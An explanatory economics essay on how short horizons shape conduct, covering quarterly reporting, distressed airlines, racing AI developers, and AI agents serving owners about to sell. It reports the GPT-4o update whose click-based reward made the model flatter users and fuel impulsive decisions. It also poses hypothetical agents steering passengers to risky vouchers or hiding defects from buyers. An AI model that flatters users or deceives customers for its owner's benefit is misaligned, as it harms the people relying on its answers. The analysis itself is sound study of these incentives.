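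The most favourable evidence for the proposal on short-sightedness comes from the years when American companies began reporting more often. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) studied companies that went from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. They found that investment fell substantially as reports became more frequent, and concluded that short-sighted management was the most likely cause. Fu and colleagues studied the same period and found that more frequent reporting also reduced innovation.

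Yet an earlier study by Fu and colleagues found that frequent reports lowered the return that investors demanded, because they had less reason to fear that others knew more than they did. A lower cost of capital makes distant profits worth more. More frequent reporting may therefore shorten managers' horizons while lengthening shareholders', and theory alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger. The SEC also warns against reading too much into these studies, because markets have changed so much since 1970.

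Newer evidence from abroad is mixed. When European companies had to move from half-yearly to quarterly reports, Ernstberger and colleagues found more overproduction and more cuts in discretionary spending, both of which raise current reported earnings. In Singapore, only companies above a size threshold had to report quarterly, so Kajüter and colleagues could compare companies just above and just below it. They found no sign that the requirement made companies invest short-sightedly, although it did reduce the value of smaller ones.

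Both sides of the American debate cite Britain, which began requiring quarterly statements in 2007 and stopped in 2014. Atkins has said that half-yearly reporting caused no significant problems there, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Atkins* (2026). Opponents reply that half-yearly reporting did nothing for investment either, and a study by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, found that the 2007 requirement had no significant effect on investment. But British companies only had to describe their position in general terms, and many gave no figure for sales or earnings. A statement without an earnings figure gives a manager little to inflate, so Britain hardly tested the effect of reporting quarterly earnings.

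An optional rule may also change less than its supporters hope. AJ Bell Investcentre notes that barely 10% of British companies stopped reporting quarterly when they were allowed to. Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2016) give one possible reason in *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft*. In their model, precise earnings figures lead managers to neglect things that nobody can verify, such as customer satisfaction, and some companies would do better to publish less. Porsche made a similar argument in 2001, when it refused to report quarterly and lost its place in a German share index. But a manager who has just had a good quarter will want to publish the results anyway. Investors then take other companies' silence as bad news, and soon everyone publishes. Edmans and colleagues conclude that limiting disclosure could help even though letting companies choose would not.

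The quarterly filing is seldom the first news of a company's profits. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News, So Why Keep It?* explains that the form serves more as a standard, reviewed record. Most companies announce their earnings separately, often before they file, and no rule would stop them from continuing to do so. A company that dropped the filing but kept the announcement would save some money, but its managers would still have a forecast to meet every three months.

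By 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original letters opposed the SEC's proposal to let companies report semiannually instead of quarterly, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. SEC chair Paul Atkins replied that many of the writers had misunderstood a rule that leaves the choice to companies, according to Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026). Business organisations have largely supported that choice, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Proposal to Allow Optional Semiannual Reporting Draws* (2026). The number of letters reflects how well opponents organised more than it reflects the economics. The Council of Institutional Investors' opposition, set out in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting with Semiannual* (2026), is more informative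 because its members include large pension funds. These funds have some of the longest horizons of any shareholders and should be among the first to gain if fewer reports made companies more patient.

The SEC itself expects little effect on investments that pay off in five or ten years, and it suggests that executive pay may matter more than the reporting calendar. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a page from the campaign against the rule, also makes this point about pay, and the evidence on vesting shares supports it. The bracket supplier example shows why the calendar matters little for a long relationship. Suppose the company scores its purchasing agent at the end of each reporting period, and the agent breaks its promise in March to save $30,000. The supplier's harder terms begin in April and cost $2,500 a quarter. A score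 that closes on 31 March counts none of that cost and one that closes on 30 June counts only $2,500, so the agent scores well by breaking the promise in both cases.

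## Airlines in financial trouble and the service they provide

The owners of a company that may soon be unable to pay its debts can't count on it existing next year, as a manager chasing a quarterly target usually does. Their exit hazard is high, so they should be more willing to use up the company's good reputation. American airlines provide a test of this, because many have come close to failure and the Department of Transportation publishes monthly figures on their late flights and lost bags. In *Airline Financial Distress and Customer Satisfaction*, Ribbink, Hofer and Dresner (2009) report more than 140 airline bankruptcy filings in about 25 years.

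### Who pays for lost goodwill

*Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) analyses how debt changes a company's incentive to keep quality high. The theory matters most where customers discover a cut in quality only after they have paid. A company that cuts quality saves money at once and loses customers later. If it has defaulted by then, its creditors own what is left and bear much of the loss.

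Suppose an airline can save $8 million this year by employing fewer baggage handlers, and pays the savings to its shareholders. Passengers find out when their suitcases go missing, and next year the airline is worth $10 million less as a result. Ignore ordinary discounting, and assume that shareholders get nothing in a default. If the chance of default is 5%, the shareholders expect to bear $9.5 million of the loss, so they keep the handlers. They gain from cutting once the chance of default passes 20%. At 30%, they expect to bear only $7 million of the loss, so cutting gains them $1 million. The creditors expect to lose $3 million, so the two groups together are $2 million worse off.

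When the loss recurs every year, the owner bears it only until the company defaults. If the chance of default is 20% a year, an owner who discounts at 10% will break the promise to the bracket supplier for any saving above about $26,700. With no risk of default, the saving would have to exceed $100,000.

Customers who understand this will pay less for a heavily indebted company's product even while the quality is still good, so debt can lower the company's value before quality declines.

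Maksimovic and Titman show that debt can also have the opposite effect, making a company's promise of quality more believable, when its assets would sell for a high price in liquidation. An airline that owns its aircraft free of debt could cheat its passengers, close down and sell the planes. If lenders have first claim on the planes, the shareholders get little from closing and need the passengers to come back. Aircraft are fairly easy to resell, so the theory's prediction for airlines is less clear, although many airlines lease their planes and could not sell them.

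The example also depends on the $8 million reaching the shareholders. Lenders often forbid a struggling company to pay dividends. If the money has to stay in the airline, the creditors take it, along with the damaged business, in a default. At a 30% chance of default, the shareholders then have an expected gain of $5.6 million against an expected loss of $7 million, so they keep the handlers. Noe, Rebello and Rietz (2012) make a related argument in *Product Market Efficiency*. In their model, short-term outside finance discourages a company from cutting quality, because most of the gain goes to outside investors, whose claims rise in value.

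### Lost bags and late flights

An airline in financial distress struggles to pay its debts but still owes them in full. An airline in Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law for companies that hope to survive, keeps flying while a court protects it from its creditors. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, studied the two conditions separately. They measured quality by mishandled baggage and on-time performance, and also studied fares. Their estimates allow for the fact that bad service can cause financial trouble as well as result from it. They found that quality fell when airlines were in distress, as the simple version of the theory predicts, but that it was better in bankruptcy than in distress.

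Ciliberto and Schenone (2012), in *Are the Bankrupt Skies the Friendliest?*, measured how much airline service improves in bankruptcy. They followed routes between the 50 largest American metropolitan areas from 1997 to 2007, when United, Delta, Northwest and ATA each filed for bankruptcy and US Airways filed twice. They left out the two quarters before each filing, when a struggling airline might already have cut its service. During bankruptcy, the number of flights arriving at least 15 minutes late fell by 9% and cancellations fell by 8%, compared with the same airline's earlier record on the same route. After bankruptcy, delays returned to their earlier level and cancellations rose to 3% above theirs. The airlines also switched to newer types of aircraft, the only improvement that lasted.

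Bankrupt airlines fly less, which makes it easier to be punctual, but Ciliberto and Schenone adjusted for the number of flights. Their result does depend on adjusting for industry-wide changes. Without that adjustment, delays appeared to rise during bankruptcy at both the bankrupt airlines and their competitors.

The law gives a bankrupt airline several ways to improve its service. It can return old aircraft to the companies that leased them, give up poorly placed gates and spend the savings on the flights that remain. It can also rewrite its labour contracts, which speeds up boarding if it replaces inefficient staff but slows it down if it loses gate agents it needs. Passengers who fear that an airline is about to disappear may also need more persuading to book. This gives the airline a reason to be punctual, but that reason weakens once the danger has passed.

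Ribbink and colleagues found that airlines in worse financial health were more punctual and mishandled fewer bags, which seems to contradict Phillips and Sertsios. They rated the finances of more than 20 airlines between 1998 and 2006 with Altman's Z-score, a formula that combines several accounting ratios to predict bankruptcy. An airline with average finances arrived on time 77.5% of the time and mishandled 5 bags per 1,000 passengers. For an airline one standard deviation worse off, the predicted figures were 78.3% and 4.76. The researchers suggest that a troubled airline improves its service to win back customers, while a stable one sees no reason to change.

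Distress may not have caused the better service. By the usual cut-off, only 12 of Ribbink and colleagues' 428 quarterly observations came from financially healthy airlines, so they mostly compared airlines with weak finances to airlines with weaker ones. They also did not separate distress from bankruptcy, and if service improves in bankruptcy, the bankrupt airlines could account for some of the result. Their published estimates appear to compare airlines with one another, not each airline with its own past. Hawaiian Airlines, for example, arrived on time 94% of the time, but it flies in mild weather and spent part of the period in bankruptcy. Ribbink and colleagues acknowledge that service may also affect finances, and they used the previous quarter's financial score to reduce this problem.

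Ma and Wang (2023), in *Financial distress and service decisions*, offer another way to reconcile the studies. They counted lost bags, passengers denied boarding, and only those delays and cancellations for which the airline was responsible. The effect of distress on service depended on the airline's unit costs, so studies that average over different mixes of airlines could easily disagree.

Bankruptcy is also unlikely to improve service at an airline that has little hope of surviving it. Ciliberto and Schenone excluded companies that filed for liquidation, and all the airlines they name as bankrupt in their sample emerged from bankruptcy. Spirit Airlines was in bankruptcy when it shut down in 2026. According to ACSI's *Spirit Airlines Shutdown and the Value of Customer Satisfaction to Strategic Resilience* (2026), Spirit cut its schedule steeply in its final months, and its customer service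 weakened as restructuring talks faltered. When it stopped flying, passengers had few options for rebooking and had to seek refunds through the bankruptcy proceedings.

### Accidents

Passengers notice a lost bag the same day, and they can look up an airline's punctuality. But they can't judge its maintenance, and an airline that neglects maintenance may go years without an accident. If companies in financial trouble cut the kinds of quality that customers are slowest to notice, airlines in trouble should become less safe.

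Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin, its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, with its accidents the following year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate is imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average. The pattern is therefore unlikely to arise only because some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety.

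The link was strongest at small airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents. It had no clear effect at the largest airlines. Accidents are so rare that Rose could not rule out that the link was the same for both groups, so she also examined lesser incidents, such as near-collisions, from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. Airlines report many of these incidents themselves, so the figures are less trustworthy. But if struggling airlines hid more of their incidents, the true link at small airlines would be stronger than the one Rose found.

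However, a later study by Madsen, of Brigham Young University, analysed 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's performance departed from its profit goal, in either direction. Similarly, workplace injuries rise at companies that only just meet their earnings forecasts. If the owners' fear of losing the company were the main cause of accidents, airlines far below their goals should be the most dangerous. But the finding doesn't rule that cause out, because an airline can have a bad year by its own standards without being near default.

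### A short horizon, a lack of cash or distracted managers

Service could get worse in a troubled company because its owners become impatient. They expect to lose the company, so they no longer value the customers it will need later. But the company may also lack cash. Its owners may want to keep the baggage handlers and be unable to pay them. If a lender would charge the company 40% a year, it has to treat a dollar today as worth $1.40 next year, so it behaves as if its owner were impatient even if the owner is patient. Or managers may be distracted by dealing with lenders and lawyers, while employees on reduced pay look for other jobs, and service declines without anyone having chosen it. US Airways laid off staff and cut pay during its financial troubles. After a snowstorm on Valentine's Day 2007, more than a year after it left bankruptcy, thousands of bags were stranded in Philadelphia.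 Ribbink and colleagues blame this partly on poorly motivated employees.

Rose concluded that her data could not distinguish between limits on borrowing, the protection from losses that limited liability gives shareholders, and reputation. Evidence from Chapter 11 bankruptcies helps somewhat, because Chapter 11 relieves a shortage of cash but gives managers even more to negotiate. If distraction were the main problem, service should get worse in bankruptcy, but Ciliberto and Schenone found that it improved. A lack of cash fits better. It also fits Rose's finding on small airlines, which probably find it harder to borrow, though she notes that regulators may also watch large airlines more closely. A short horizon could also explain some of the improvement, since creditors who expect to take over the company have a reason to protect its goodwill. But then the improvement should have lasted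 after the airline left bankruptcy with less debt, and it did not.

Some companies cheat their customers even when they are not short of cash. Ciliberto and Schenone recount that Beech-Nut, an American maker of baby food, was in financial trouble in 1977 when it began buying apple concentrate from a supplier that charged up to 25% less than the market price. The concentrate was mostly sugar and syrup. Nestlé, a much larger company, bought Beech-Nut in 1979, but the new management dismissed scientists' warnings and kept buying the concentrate. Customers could not easily detect the fraud, and it remained profitable under the rich new owner.

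The airline studies give fairly good evidence that financial trouble can reduce service quality, but they do not isolate the owners' time horizon as the cause.

Of the three explanations, a short horizon applies most directly to a company whose customers deal with AI agents, provided that someone changes the agents' instructions or scores to match. Suppose an airline owes a passenger $200 for a cancelled flight, and its AI agent offers a $250 voucher instead. If there is a 30% chance that the airline will fail before the passenger can use the voucher, the voucher costs the airline's owners $175 on average, even if every voucher replaces the sale of a full-price ticket. The passenger, who does not know about this risk, may think the offer generous. A human clerk who has heard rumours about the airline might advise taking the cash, but an AI agent instructed to promote vouchers may have no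 information about the airline's finances. A single change to those instructions can also alter every conversation the same day.

The effects of an airline's lack of cash on its service apply in part to companies that use AI agents. Giving a passenger the correct departure time takes an AI agent about as much effort as giving a wrong one, so a company's lack of cash is no reason for its agent to be less honest. But the company may switch to a cheaper and less capable model, or stop the agent from granting refunds the company can't afford. Even patient owners might do both, in which case their patience wouldn't help customers.

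Distraction matters less for the agent, which does not worry about its pay or leave for a competitor, but it can still affect the agent's supervisors. If they are busy with creditors, nobody may notice that the agent is quoting last month's schedule or sending complaints to a department that no longer exists.

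## AI developers racing one another

Even a well-run company with plenty of cash can act as if it had little time left when a competitor may reach the market first. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other companies that build the most capable AI models are in this position. They sell similar products, and any of them can lose customers when a rival releases a new model.

### A rival's chance of winning works like a discount rate

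Economists first analysed such races as competitions for patents. In models by Glenn Loury (1979) and by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980), several companies look for the same invention, and the first to find it gets everything. For a given level of spending, each company has a constant chance of success per unit of time, and spending more raises that chance.

The rivals' combined yearly rate of success, a, adds to the company's discount rate, r, just as an exit hazard does. A benefit that arrives after t years, and only if no rival has won by then, therefore has a weight today of e^(−(r + a)t). At r = 10% a year, a benefit three years away has a weight of 0.74 without rivals. If a is 0.5, which gives the rivals about a 39% chance of winning within a year, the weight falls to 0.17, and the company would give up a dollar today only for a prize of at least about $6 in three years.

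This calculation assumes that the company loses the whole benefit if a rival wins. If it kept half, the weight would be 0.45. The AI market so far looks closer to the second case, because customers can switch back when a better model comes out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对GPT-6 Astra竞争压力* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, Astra soon had about 13% of the business spending on AI that the expenses company Ramp tracks, against about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in the third quarter, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The loss could be total if the first company to build a far more powerful system could shut the others out for good. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of a race may overestimate what the winner gains, and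 that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A developer that hurries may therefore raise the hazard of a rival winning first.

A shorter horizon doesn't always make a company hurry, either. In Loury's model, companies pay for their research upfront. More rivals make each company less likely to get its money back, so each spends less. In Lee and Wilde's model, companies pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. A rival that might finish any month makes staying in the race less valuable, so winning now is worth more by comparison, and each company spends more. AI developers face both kinds of cost, since they commit to data centres years ahead but pay researchers by the month.

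### Taking risks to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − E if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where E (enmity) is how much a team minds losing.

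Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the stronger one leads by D. The weaker team can overtake by cutting safety. Its expected payoff is y if it wins at safety level y, and (1 − E)x if it lets the leader win at level x, so it is willing to cut safety to y = (1 − E)x. To stay ahead even then, the leader can exceed that safety level by at most D, so x = (1 − E)x + D, which gives x = D/E. If D is larger than E, the leader can choose full safety and still stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. With the same lead, if each team cares only about winning, so that E = 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

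Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the typical lead. If E = 1 and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. *Racing to the precipice* also shows that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes this model as a static game, in which the teams choose once and the outcome follows. The model has no discount rate, so a team with unlimited patience would cut safety just as far as an impatient one. A developer that takes more risks because of a rival therefore hasn't necessarily become less patient, and making it more patient might not help.

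In a longer race, a team can suffer later for earlier carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race with many rounds. Teams that skip precautions work faster and take a larger share of the market, but they earn nothing if customers find out. If skipping precautions makes a team 50% faster, it gets 60% of the market against a careful rival instead of 50%. Leaving aside the final prize and the cost of the precautions, skipping them earns the team more on average unless the chance of exposure is above one in six.

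In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study, participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last choice, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their general attitude to risk did not explain the pattern by itself. The experiment was an idealised game, so it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in a company with lawyers, regulators and customers.

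### What a month's delay has to achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines a race with a discount rate. It models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, a catastrophe could wipe out the value of every developer. Slower development leaves more time for safety research, and Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts the delay. He measures the danger as cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks.

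Three developers each discount at 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year. If one rule bound all three, they would accept a month's delay as long as it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. For a developer that chooses alone, arriving a month sooner is worth the same 0.25% plus another 2.5% from better odds of becoming the market leader. Its rivals would carry on if it waited, so its own delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would. It would therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three lowered the hazard by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 points. If the reduction were 5 points, all three would accept the delay under a common rule, but each would refuse it in a race. The hurdle is far above any developer's own discount rate, as it is for Stein's manager.

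| Who sets the pace | Hurdle for one more month (points) | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for three developers | 0.25 | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0 | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3 | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 10.6 | 15 | 81% |

In this model, a developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of becoming the market leader, compared with one in three if all are level. The figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure how impatient real developers are. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that three developers would race at that speed. If the contest is half as strong, the period lasts about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49%.

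The model can be used to compare remedies. The risk falls much less if a single developer slows down than if all follow a common rule. If all of them use a quarter of their computing power for safety instead of a twentieth, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%, partly because they also race faster. For the same reason, Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they published all their discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, they publish late and leave things out.

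### Interest rates before transformative AI

A race shortens only its participants' horizons, but expecting powerful AI soon could make everyone discount the future more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer soon, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later, or if they think AI may kill them. In either case, people lend less and interest rates rise.

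In the simplest version of the theory, the interest rate after inflation is the sum of people's basic impatience, the expected growth rate of their consumption and the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10%, it rises to 11%. If they expect growth of 2% and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it is 8%. Suppose a business owner's bracket supplier would respond to a broken promise with harder terms that cost the owner $10,000 a year. At a rate of 3%, the owner should keep the promise unless breaking it saves more than about $333,000. At 11%, the limit is about $91,000. An owner who then broke the promise to save $100,000 would not be myopic, because later money really would be worth less.

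In their original essay, Chow and colleagues noted that interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was far off or the markets were badly wrong about it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If it brings new goods, such as a cure for a disease that no money can treat today, a dollar may be worth more later, which gives people a reason to save. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives a different reason to expect high interest rates. In his model, a household's wealth when the technology arrives determines how much automated labour it controls, so households compete to be rich by then. This competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. Since high rates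 in his model accompany a rush to accumulate wealth, interest rates are not a simple measure of how little people care about the future.

Interest rates rose in 2026, and a Reuters report carried by 凤凰网 linked the rise to investors wanting to know when AI companies would make a profit. But inflation or heavy borrowing can also raise rates, so the increase doesn't show that lenders expect transformative AI.

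### How developers have behaved

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangers, down from months previously. OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient. The same month, it revised its Preparedness Framework. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change publicly. Anthropic's policy at the time also allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them.

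These clauses make a company's caution depend on its rivals' caution, much like the participants' choices in the race experiment. They are weak evidence of impatience, because a second dangerous model adds less danger if one is already available elsewhere, and a perfectly patient company could make the same decision.

A year later, the competition had intensified. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering a new model to counter GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic was still assessing the new model's safety, according to 凤凰网. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. That position is rational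 in Gan's model, but it leaves every developer waiting for the others.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers feared that executives would put profit first. Employees can see risks that outsiders can't, but those with serious worries are also more likely to talk to a journalist. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so was costly.

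The stock market could now add to the pressure from rivals. Anthropic went public in November, after SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in its own offering in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (2026), Parekh expects OpenAI to follow next year. Anthropic's employees could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). Its directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit, but Sharma asks in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not been public long enough to tell.

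### Evidence of patience

Other facts suggest that developers and their investors look far ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic lost money for years while building better models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) puts Anthropic's committed spending on infrastructure at $900.9 billion, compared with revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months. If its managers gave a benefit three years away a weight of only 0.17, they could justify such commitments only by expecting enormous returns. But a developer in a hurry to win would also spend heavily on data centres, so this spending doesn't show whether developers are patient or hasty. Any haste is unlikely to come from a shortage of cash, given these sums and the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand by Mowshowitz's count.

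The delay in EconoTimes' title is more informative, because a racing developer gives up time reluctantly. Anthropic postponed training a new model by more than a month to protect it against theft. It did so partly out of self-interest, since a stolen model could end up with a competitor. Both companies also forgo revenue by not releasing models far more powerful than those they sell. But they can still use these models in their own research, so they give up less of their lead than it appears. ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

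Amodei argues that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety. If business customers pay for trust, a careless release costs a developer future sales, which are worth protecting even in a race. Anthropic's prospectus, however, warns that safety measures may slow the company's progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had also suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's public-benefit duty.

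### The update that made ChatGPT flattering

Competition affects which models developers release and when. A developer's short-term measures can also directly shape how a model behaves, as happened in April 2025 when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in detail. The updated model tried too hard to please people. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

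OpenAI trains such a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click under an answer. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

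Diluting the primary signal in this way can reverse a ranking without anyone intending it. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66 if clicks have a fifth of the weight, but the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.65 if clicks have half.

OpenAI's checks before the launch gave mixed results. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed this. OpenAI trusted the users' verdict and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions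 to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up or thumbs-down click records how someone feels on reading an answer. If a man asks whether he should quit his job to open a restaurant, and the model calls the idea brilliant, he may click thumbs-up within seconds, but no click will record it if the restaurant fails a year later. A model that learns from clicks alone in effect gives no weight to anything that happens after the conversation, however patient the developer's owners are.

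OpenAI doesn't blame competition in its account, and clicks are also much easier to collect than evidence of how people's lives turned out. The quick reversal suggests that the company did not want a flattering model, even to get good ratings. It promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good, and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so at that pace it would have changed the model about twice more before it had a six-month measure of satisfaction with any one version.

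## An AI agent whose owner is about to sell the business

An owner who is about to sell a business will soon stop dealing with its customers, whereas OpenAI had to keep dealing with ChatGPT's users after it withdrew the flattering model. If the owner writes an AI agent's instructions or decides how to score it, the agent may treat customers as if the relationship were nearly over. Whether it does depends on how soon customers notice bad treatment and whether a buyer will pay for the business's reputation.

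### One sale a day

In this invented example, an online shop repairs used phones and sells one a day. An AI agent orders the parts, writes the descriptions and sets the prices. The owner discounts at 33% a year and has a 50% chance of leaving within a year, in which case the shop closes and the owner gets nothing for it. If the agent cheats and customers find out, bad reviews will lower the price of every later phone by $20. This daily loss of $20 is L in the promise-keeping condition.

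This owner values a dollar due tomorrow at 0.99922 of a dollar today and has a 0.99810 chance of still owning the shop tomorrow. Multiplying these gives a daily discount factor d of 0.99732, so the multiplier d/(1 − d) is about 373. A loss L of $20 a day that starts at once therefore counts as 373L, or about $7,460 today. For an owner who discounts at 5% a year and never leaves, the same loss counts as about 7,480L, or $149,600.

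The first owner is extremely impatient, with an effective annual discount rate of 166%. But this owner still counts the lower prices that would follow a lie as a loss of $7,460, far more than the agent could gain by describing one scratched phone as spotless. If the shop sold only one phone a year, that loss would be about $12, and lying would be profitable. Daily sales discourage the lie because the buyer sees the scratch as soon as the parcel arrives, so the agent gets one day's extra profit and the shop then earns less on every later sale.

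### Damage that customers notice late

Suppose instead that the agent orders cheap batteries, which save $15 a phone and fail after two years. By the time the bad reviews start, the owner has probably left, and discounting has shrunk the remaining loss, so it counts as only about 53 L, or $1,050.

The agent can also keep installing cheap batteries every day until the first ones fail. To the impatient owner, two years of savings are worth about 320 days' savings today, or $4,800, so the batteries are easily profitable, as they would be at any saving above about $3.30 a phone. The patient owner would gain about $10,400 from the batteries but lose about $135,700, and would refuse them unless they saved more than $195 a phone.

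The delay therefore hurts in two ways, by making the loss smaller and giving the agent more time to profit. Frequent dealing makes up for impatience if customers notice cheating quickly, but otherwise it just gives the agent more chances to cheat before anyone complains.

### A known last day

If the owner is certain to leave in 30 days and gains nothing from a sale, a loss that starts immediately costs the owner at most 30 L, or $600. A loss that starts on the second-to-last day costs $20, and one that starts on the last day costs nothing.

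An owner with a steady 50% yearly chance of leaving stays for 527 days on average, and the multiplier remains at 373 throughout. If the same owner knew from the start that the stay would last exactly 527 days, the multiplier would start higher, at about 432. It would fall below 373 after about three months and keep falling to zero, so a known end date does most of its harm near the end.

The problem is worse if customers also know when the owner will sell. They will expect the shop to cheat on the last day whatever it did before, so they will pay less that day. Being honest the day before therefore can't raise the last day's price, and customers can expect cheating on that day as well. In strict theory, this reasoning runs back to the present and destroys the reputation at once. The reasoning fails if customers think the seller may be honest by nature, because a good record is then evidence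 of honesty. Economists usually treat such sellers as a convenient assumption, but an AI agent trained to be honest under any owner would actually be such a seller.

### Selling the name

Owners who leave a business often sell it, and the price may include something for its reputation. If the buyer pays for a share s of the reputation's remaining value, the owner loses only the share 1 − s on leaving, so the exit hazard h counts only as h(1 − s). A 50% chance of leaving within a year corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.69 a year. With s = 0.8, that hazard counts as 0.14, as if the chance of leaving within the year were 13%, and a loss that starts at once is worth about 861 L, or $17,200.

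| | Owner has nothing to sell | Owner can sell the name, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner may leave any day, loss starts at once | 373 L | 861 L |
| Owner may leave any day, loss starts after two years | 53 L | 369 L |
| Owner leaves in 30 days, loss starts at once | at most 30 L | about 700 L |

The right-hand column assumes that the buyer foresees the damage and is as impatient, and as likely to leave, as the seller. The sale makes the largest difference in the last month, when the owner would otherwise have almost no reason to behave. A patient buyer would make a larger difference. If the buyer discounts at 5%, plans to stay and pays 80% of what the reputation is worth to it, the figure in the first row rises from 861 L to about 4,600 L. The seller is still as impatient as before, but damage to the reputation now lowers the price a patient buyer will pay.

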